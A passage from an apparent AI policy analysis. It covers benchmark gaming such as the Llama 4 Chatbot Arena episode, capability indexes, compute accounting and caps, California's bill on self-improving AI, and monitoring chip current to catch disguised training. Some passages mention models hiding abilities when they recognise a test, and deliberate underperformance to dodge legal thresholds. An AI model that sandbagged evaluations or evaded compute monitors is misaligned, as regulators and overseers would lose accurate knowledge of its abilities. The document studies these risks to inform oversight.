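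Estimates vary on how far behind such developers are. Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that open models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The two figures cover different models, and Epoch measured general capability, so the lag on a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. K3's third place in Artificial Analysis's tests also suggests a gap of months rather than years. These findings don't isolate the effect of distillation, because a developer that worked alone could also trail by a few months.

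If Chinese developers do depend on American teacher models, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to answer the objection that American limits on AI development would simply let China win. The strength of the argument depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American models, and that reliance would weaken over time if they had to manage without them.

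Distillation requires someone to do the large training run, but only once. DeepSeek published R1's parameters under a licence that expressly allows distillation, and s1 soon switched from Gemini's answers to R1's. A developer can run an open teacher on its own chips and use the teacher's full output probabilities, and no company can count the developer's queries or close its account.

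## Benchmark scores as a replacement for compute

Better algorithms, extra inference and distillation can all make a model stronger than its training compute suggests. Critics of compute thresholds, such as the Center for Data Innovation, therefore want governments to judge models by what they can do. The usual way to measure this is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is still a proxy. AI companies have competed over benchmark scores for years, so there is plenty of evidence about how reliable the scores remain when something depends on them.

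### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a rating for each model, much like an Elo rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a paper on private evaluators, warned in March 2025 that some models might be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

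Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, the following month. In a launch statement that Willison quotes, Meta's head of generative AI advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it was not the one people could download.

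LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the version Meta had released, which came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had openly labelled the high-scoring version as experimental, but many people assumed it matched the public release (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it updated its policies to promote fair and reproducible evaluations (Willison, 2025). From then on, it would score only the unmodified Maverick.

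The rating of 1417 was probably a fair measure of how much visitors liked the experimental version's answers, but it was a poor guide to the model Meta released. It was perhaps also a poor guide to ability in general, since people may vote for a friendly, well-formatted answer without checking whether it is right.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers had used the site before their launches. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons to identify models that developers were testing under other names.

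Developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one's rating. "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) reports 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from universities.

Every rating contains some luck, because it depends on who votes and what they ask. A developer that tests many versions and keeps the highest rating will tend to pick a lucky one. To measure this, the researchers entered the same small model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

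A model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52% of votes, but that lead can move it up several places in a crowded ranking. If the margins of error are 95% confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would score on average roughly 20 points above the model's true rating. The gain would be larger if the versions actually differed. The paper's simulations are harder to interpret because it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

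Singh and colleagues did not have the ratings of Meta's private versions, so they could not calculate how much Meta had gained. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had noticed that one appeared less often than its rivals. They asked LMArena to publish every rating permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. They also asked it to show different developers' models more evenly and to announce removals. LMArena had listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing.

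LMArena disputed the study, replying that developers could not simply report their highest test score because it published scores only for models they had released. It also said that many of the paper's numbers were wrong and that the simulations were flawed because the best of several versions may really be better. That last point is fair, but it does not apply to the two identical entries. And in the Llama 4 case, LMArena had ranked a version that Meta had not released.

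### Other ways a score can mislead

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test but has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score

20% + 80% × 50% = 60%

Training on questions that merely resemble the test can also raise a score. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on Chatbot Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks.

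Testing a closed model on a benchmark with secret questions means sending those questions to the developer's computers. In 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private puzzles, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

Benchmarks also become too easy, usually within one to three years by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI used the ARC Prize puzzles to demonstrate o3 in 2024. The best score on them is now 99%, so they are of little use for comparing the leading models.

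A benchmark score also depends on test conditions such as the prompt, the tools and the inference budget. Claude Fable 5.2 tops Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum effort setting, where the average task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A customer who uses a cheaper setting may get noticeably worse answers. Rankings also depend on how testers treat refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It ranked at or near the top of several benchmarks when an older Claude model answered the refused questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

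Finally, a model that recognises it is being tested could hide an ability, which makes a low score harder to trust. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that capability scores are wrong, because alignment evaluations examine a model's behaviour rather than its capability.

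### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Each benchmark is useful for only a few years, so comparing models over a longer period requires combining many of them. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

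expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

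Epoch uses software to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, rather than setting the difficulties by hand. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger, and this helps to show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

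A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean every test ranked the models in the same order. This is high enough for a useful average, but the average hides some differences. When GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, it scored 170 on maths but only 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

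Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was Astra's 169. The table gives Epoch's 90% ranges for some slightly older models, calculated before Epoch changed its statistical method in November.

| Model | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
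| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an error of three points equals about two and a half months of progress. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, which Epoch puts at 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

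These ranges don't cover every source of error. Epoch treats a perfect score as 99.9% because the formula never reaches 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points. Other scores usually limit the effect of this choice, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that it still matters.

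The released Llama 4 Maverick has an ECI of 132 and ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out. Combining many tests makes it harder for a developer to gain much by tuning a model for one of them, but it does not help if developers tune for benchmarks in general. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones, which would mean that open models are further behind than their scores suggest.

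### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a human expert takes to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

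Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also based on the time a person new to the project would need, and an experienced employee who already knows the code might need much less.

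GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes its width to METR having few very long tasks and having only guessed how long people would take on some of them. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

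The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

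In a November update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A model's time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor measure of its judgement.

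### Tying legal duties to an index

The European Commission already considers benchmark results when it designates models or weighs rebuttals, and China's draft export controls would cover the ten most capable models. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and define frontier models by capability alone.

A fixed score would have a clear advantage over a fixed amount of compute as a threshold, because better algorithms would not erode it. A model with an ECI of 160 has the same measured ability whether its developer used 10^25 or 10^27 operations. Companies could also use a relative trigger, as some have done with effective compute. At the current pace, a rule to retest after every five-point rise would require testing about every four months.

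But the scores are not very stable. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results do not. Epoch's score for Astra went from 166 to 169 within about two months, so a legal threshold of 168 would have missed the model at first and covered it later. A threshold based on rank would have similar problems. Among models released up to the beginning of August 2026, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.8 Max were around tenth place and only 0.1 points apart, far less than the error in either score. A law could freeze one version of an index, but its benchmarks would soon become too easy.

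A legal threshold would also reverse the incentive developers had to score high on Chatbot Arena, because a company trying to avoid a duty would want a low score. Evaluators can detect some deliberate underperformance by comparing results across tests, but it may be hard to distinguish from cautious refusals or poorly chosen settings. This is a good reason not to rely on a single published number, though an index could still be one piece of evidence.

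### How capability tests compare with compute

| | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Available before training | Yes, as an estimate | Only as a forecast |
| Cheap | Yes, for the developer | Cheap compared with training, but slow and dependent on experts |
| Checkable by outsiders | Partly, from chip records | Yes, with access to the right version and settings |
| Close to the risk | No | Closer, if the tests cover the dangerous ability |

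The hardest advantage of compute to replace is that it can be estimated before a model is trained. Forecasts based on smaller models can miss abilities that appear abruptly or come from later training, and a government that waits for test results cannot act before the model exists.

Expert time limits benchmarking more than the cost of running models does. Claude Fable 5.2's answers for Artificial Analysis's index cost about $11,000 at list prices (275 million tokens at $40 per million), which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run. But METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and creating new tasks takes much longer. If three people each attempted 50 40-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of work.

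Outsiders can repeat a test on a public model more easily than they can reconstruct its training. They still need to know that they have the version the developer tested, which was the problem with Llama 4. To test a model that a company uses only internally, they need the company's permission or a legal right of access.

Tests track risk most closely when they resemble the harm itself. A general index can miss the risk from a specialised model, which may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. High scores don't guarantee practical ability either. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

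Testing a model directly on a dangerous task can settle questions that neither compute nor an index can. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model, working offline and without human help, built attacks that worked on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. This proves that it has a dangerous ability. It did not manage the same with Chrome, but that does not prove it can't, and Epoch thinks better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

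## Proposals to count companies and their whole use of computing

Compute thresholds and capability tests apply to one model at a time. Since 2025 several researchers and lawmakers have proposed rules that cover a company's research as a whole, so that the size of any one training run matters less. Some would regulate every company that spends enough on AI. Others would limit how much of its computing a company can use to build better models, and the proposed treaties would even restrict research on algorithms.

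### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI developers should be regulated more like banks than like medicines. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, but they often supervise a bank as a whole institution because a failure inside it can suddenly make a safe product risky. The paper's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing.

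A spending test could let officials avoid some awkward questions about training compute, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a company restarts a failed run from a saved copy, or whether all use of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a model above the threshold inventing a more efficient architecture, which the company then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A per-model law would have to specify whether the new model's origin means it is covered, while under a spending test the company has the same duties either way.

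A company-wide rule can also deal with dangers that can't be detected from any single model's compute. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or hundreds of small models might work together as agents and do what one large model could. A capable agent with little knowledge of biology might also work with a weaker model that has a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly report any major new capabilities they find, including in models they use only internally, which would avoid having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

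Unlike SB 53's revenue test, a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. But it would miss a company that builds something dangerous while spending less than the limit. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company could buy 10^27 operations for $700 million and still have $300 million to spend on everything else before reaching the limit. The test is more likely to miss a developer that follows the leaders cheaply, for instance by distilling their models.

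Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models, though they recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

They are less worried about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Bank regulators already look at who controls a group of companies, and few developers are near the frontier, so an attempt would be obvious. Deciding which spending counts may be harder, since a large technology company can use the same data centre for AI research and for its other products.

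### Accounting for every chip-hour

A company's spending shows how large its research effort is, but not how it divides its computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that companies regularly publish accounts of how they use all their chips, and then move computing away from research that makes models more capable.

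The company would start by logging every job its chips run. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who was responsible. For research jobs, the entry would also link to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For answers to customers, it would record which model the customer used and whether the company later trained a model on the exchange.

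Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by purpose. "Capabilities" work includes training stronger models, generating data for them and running experiments on better algorithms. It also includes inference that supports any of this, such as a model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. The company would separately estimate how much of its computing sat idle.

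It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, explain the method and estimate the error. An independent auditor would check the account against the company's records. The table shows an invented company before and after it moves computing away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer exchanges reused for training | 66% | 20% |
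| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress once AI takes over AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to arrange something more lasting. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

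Capping capabilities research at a fixed share of a company's computing could do little more than delay progress, because the total keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. If the company in the table grew at that rate under a 15% cap, it would regain its earlier amount of computing for capabilities research in about a year and a half. It would also have better algorithms by then, so it could achieve more with the same computing.

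On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic audit method would become unreliable once companies had a strong reason to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap.

### The line between capabilities research and other work

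Without a cap, a company has little reason to care which label a project gets. If capabilities research were capped at 15% of its computing, the company could do a fifth more of that research by relabelling work that uses 3% of its computing.

Many projects could reasonably go under either label. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A test of a model's hacking ability can supply exercises for training the next model. Engineers who make a model cheaper to run for customers also make it cheaper to use as a research assistant.

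Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This would make it harder for companies to pass off capabilities work as safety work, but it would also put a lot of safety research under the cap, where it would compete for chips with the company's next model. They admit that they cannot define the category precisely, but think the exact definition matters little as long as work outside the cap cannot greatly improve capabilities. However, someone has to judge that when an experiment starts, and the results may be unexpected.

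They also warn that a company can misclassify work without anyone meaning to deceive. Researchers who want more chips and managers who have to stay under a cap will both tend to see a project's safety benefits.

As a check, each public account would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more computing would be more likely to appear. If wrongly labelled projects used a tenth of the computing in that group, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be

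1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If they used only 2%, the chance would be about 45% in one account and about 91% over four. So sampling would probably turn up a mislabelled project within a couple of months. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

An earlier proposal from the same group is meant to avoid the problem. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether the work was really about safety. The check relies on companies being unlikely to give their best ideas to competitors. However, if some of the published work did make models more capable, every developer could use it, including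 those outside the rules.

### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

California lawmakers took up the idea of a cap within weeks. On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. In the official announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, Becker promises transparency, accountability and safeguards but does not give the bill's terms, so the details here come from press reports.

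Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly figures on how much computing they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing a company could use for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors, and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

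The next day, the same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026) gave a different account of when the limits would apply. It said the office could set them only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Limits that depend on findings might never be imposed, and companies could dispute the findings, whereas a cap that applied from the start would slow companies immediately. Neither report gives a percentage.

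The bill's effect also depends heavily on how it defines self-improvement. Governor Newsom's November recommendations had called for a similar power. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) explains the term as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that definition would exclude any project in which people still made some of the decisions. If the cap instead covered every use of AI in AI research, it might include most of a leading laboratory's work, since its programmers routinely use AI agents.

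Officials could use quarterly reviews to lower the cap as companies bought more chips, which could correct one weakness of a fixed share. But five companies would have a lot at stake in each decision, and the office making it, which mainly deals with fires and earthquakes, would need experts in AI research.

Other legislators want to halt all research of this kind temporarily. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes State Senator Jerry McNerney's proposal for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in Congress, Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similarly named bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

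### Treaties with much lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a far stricter treaty, which would limit training to 10^24 operations. Larsen and Dean mention it as one possible successor to their own plan. The treaty would have barred DeepSeek from training V3, which took more than three times that many operations.

About 80 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^24 operations in a year. Governments would therefore have to track fairly small groups of chips as well as the enormous data centres that train frontier models.

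Better algorithms would erode even a limit this low, which is why some treaty proposals, including Barnett's, would also restrict research on training methods.

Such a restriction is hard to write because a government would have to describe the dangerous algorithms before anyone had found them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the attempt could itself reveal valuable secrets to a foreign adversary. Barnett would track the researchers instead, which avoids publishing a list of forbidden ideas but means watching people who may have done nothing wrong.

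Limiting the computing available for experiments might be a better approach. Larsen and Dean's cap already includes experiments on algorithms, so it would slow this research without anyone having to name an algorithm. It would not affect ideas that researchers can work out on paper or test on a few chips. But in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the most valuable improvements showed their full benefit only at large scale, which suggests that researchers need a lot of computing to tell which ideas are worth using.

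### What the rules would record about a model below 10^26

Suppose a leading company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, as Anthropic might have done with one of its 2026 Claude models. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, the run takes

(9 × 10^25) / (0.4 × 990 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 63 million chip-hours

Under the $1 billion spending test, the rules would cover the company before it started the run. Officials would not automatically learn how much compute the model took, but they would hear about the model if it had major new capabilities, assuming the law required the kind of regular report that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

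Larsen and Dean's log would contain the whole run. If the company had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and trained the model over 90 days, the run would use about 6% of the company's computing for that period. The auditor could find the job and see its code and data, but the public would see only the total for capabilities research. That total would be about one percentage point higher if the company had used 1.08 × 10^26 operations and crossed the American threshold. The threshold would no longer matter much, but no one could tell from the log or the public figures whether the model was dangerous.

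According to press accounts, California's bill would produce similar figures every month for the five companies it covers. The bill's waiting period could also delay the company's use of the model to train others. The treaty would have prohibited the run, which is 90 times the limit.

### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

AI companies buy chips partly for research, so they will object that a cap makes part of that investment useless. Larsen and Dean propose that they use those chips to serve customers instead. In their example, computing for customers grows 2.7-fold, which would bring in more money only if customers wanted that much more AI at a profitable price. Companies would also lose ground to any competitor without a cap. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because there would be fewer good algorithms to steal. This seems plausible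 for a year or so, but less so for a long pause.

Checking the figures would also cost money, and Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out. It should be modest for companies of this size, which already record much of their customers' use to bill them. A rule for five companies would not affect start-ups.

The secrecy objection is more serious. The published shares would reveal little beyond how much a company invests in research, but the auditor would have access to code, datasets and many conversations that a rival or a foreign spy would want. The log would leave out conversations with customers whose agreements say the AI company does not keep their text. This protects those customers but makes it harder for an auditor to tell what the computing was for.

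A company could also lie about its figures. Dean and Larsen propose that large developers first report them in the safety plans they publish under SB 53, and later move them to financial reports or another channel that carries real legal liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any plan to slow AI development needs complete accounts of companies' computing use, even if the plan doesn't mention computing. A company could break a rule against using a new model internally, for example, by running it on chips that nobody was monitoring.

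Governments that distrust each other would need evidence that does not depend on a company's own records. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools to provide such evidence are not ready. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make a treaty much less costly.

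One such tool measures the electric current that a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensor outside the chip. He fitted a statistical model only to data from permitted activity, when the chip was answering requests or sitting idle. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

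The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the signals. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start.

A sensor like this could help enforce a ban on training. It would be less useful for enforcing a cap on capabilities research, because it distinguishes training from inference, and much of that research uses inference. A model attempting problems during reinforcement learning, or an AI agent designing the next experiment, may look from outside much like a model answering customers' questions.
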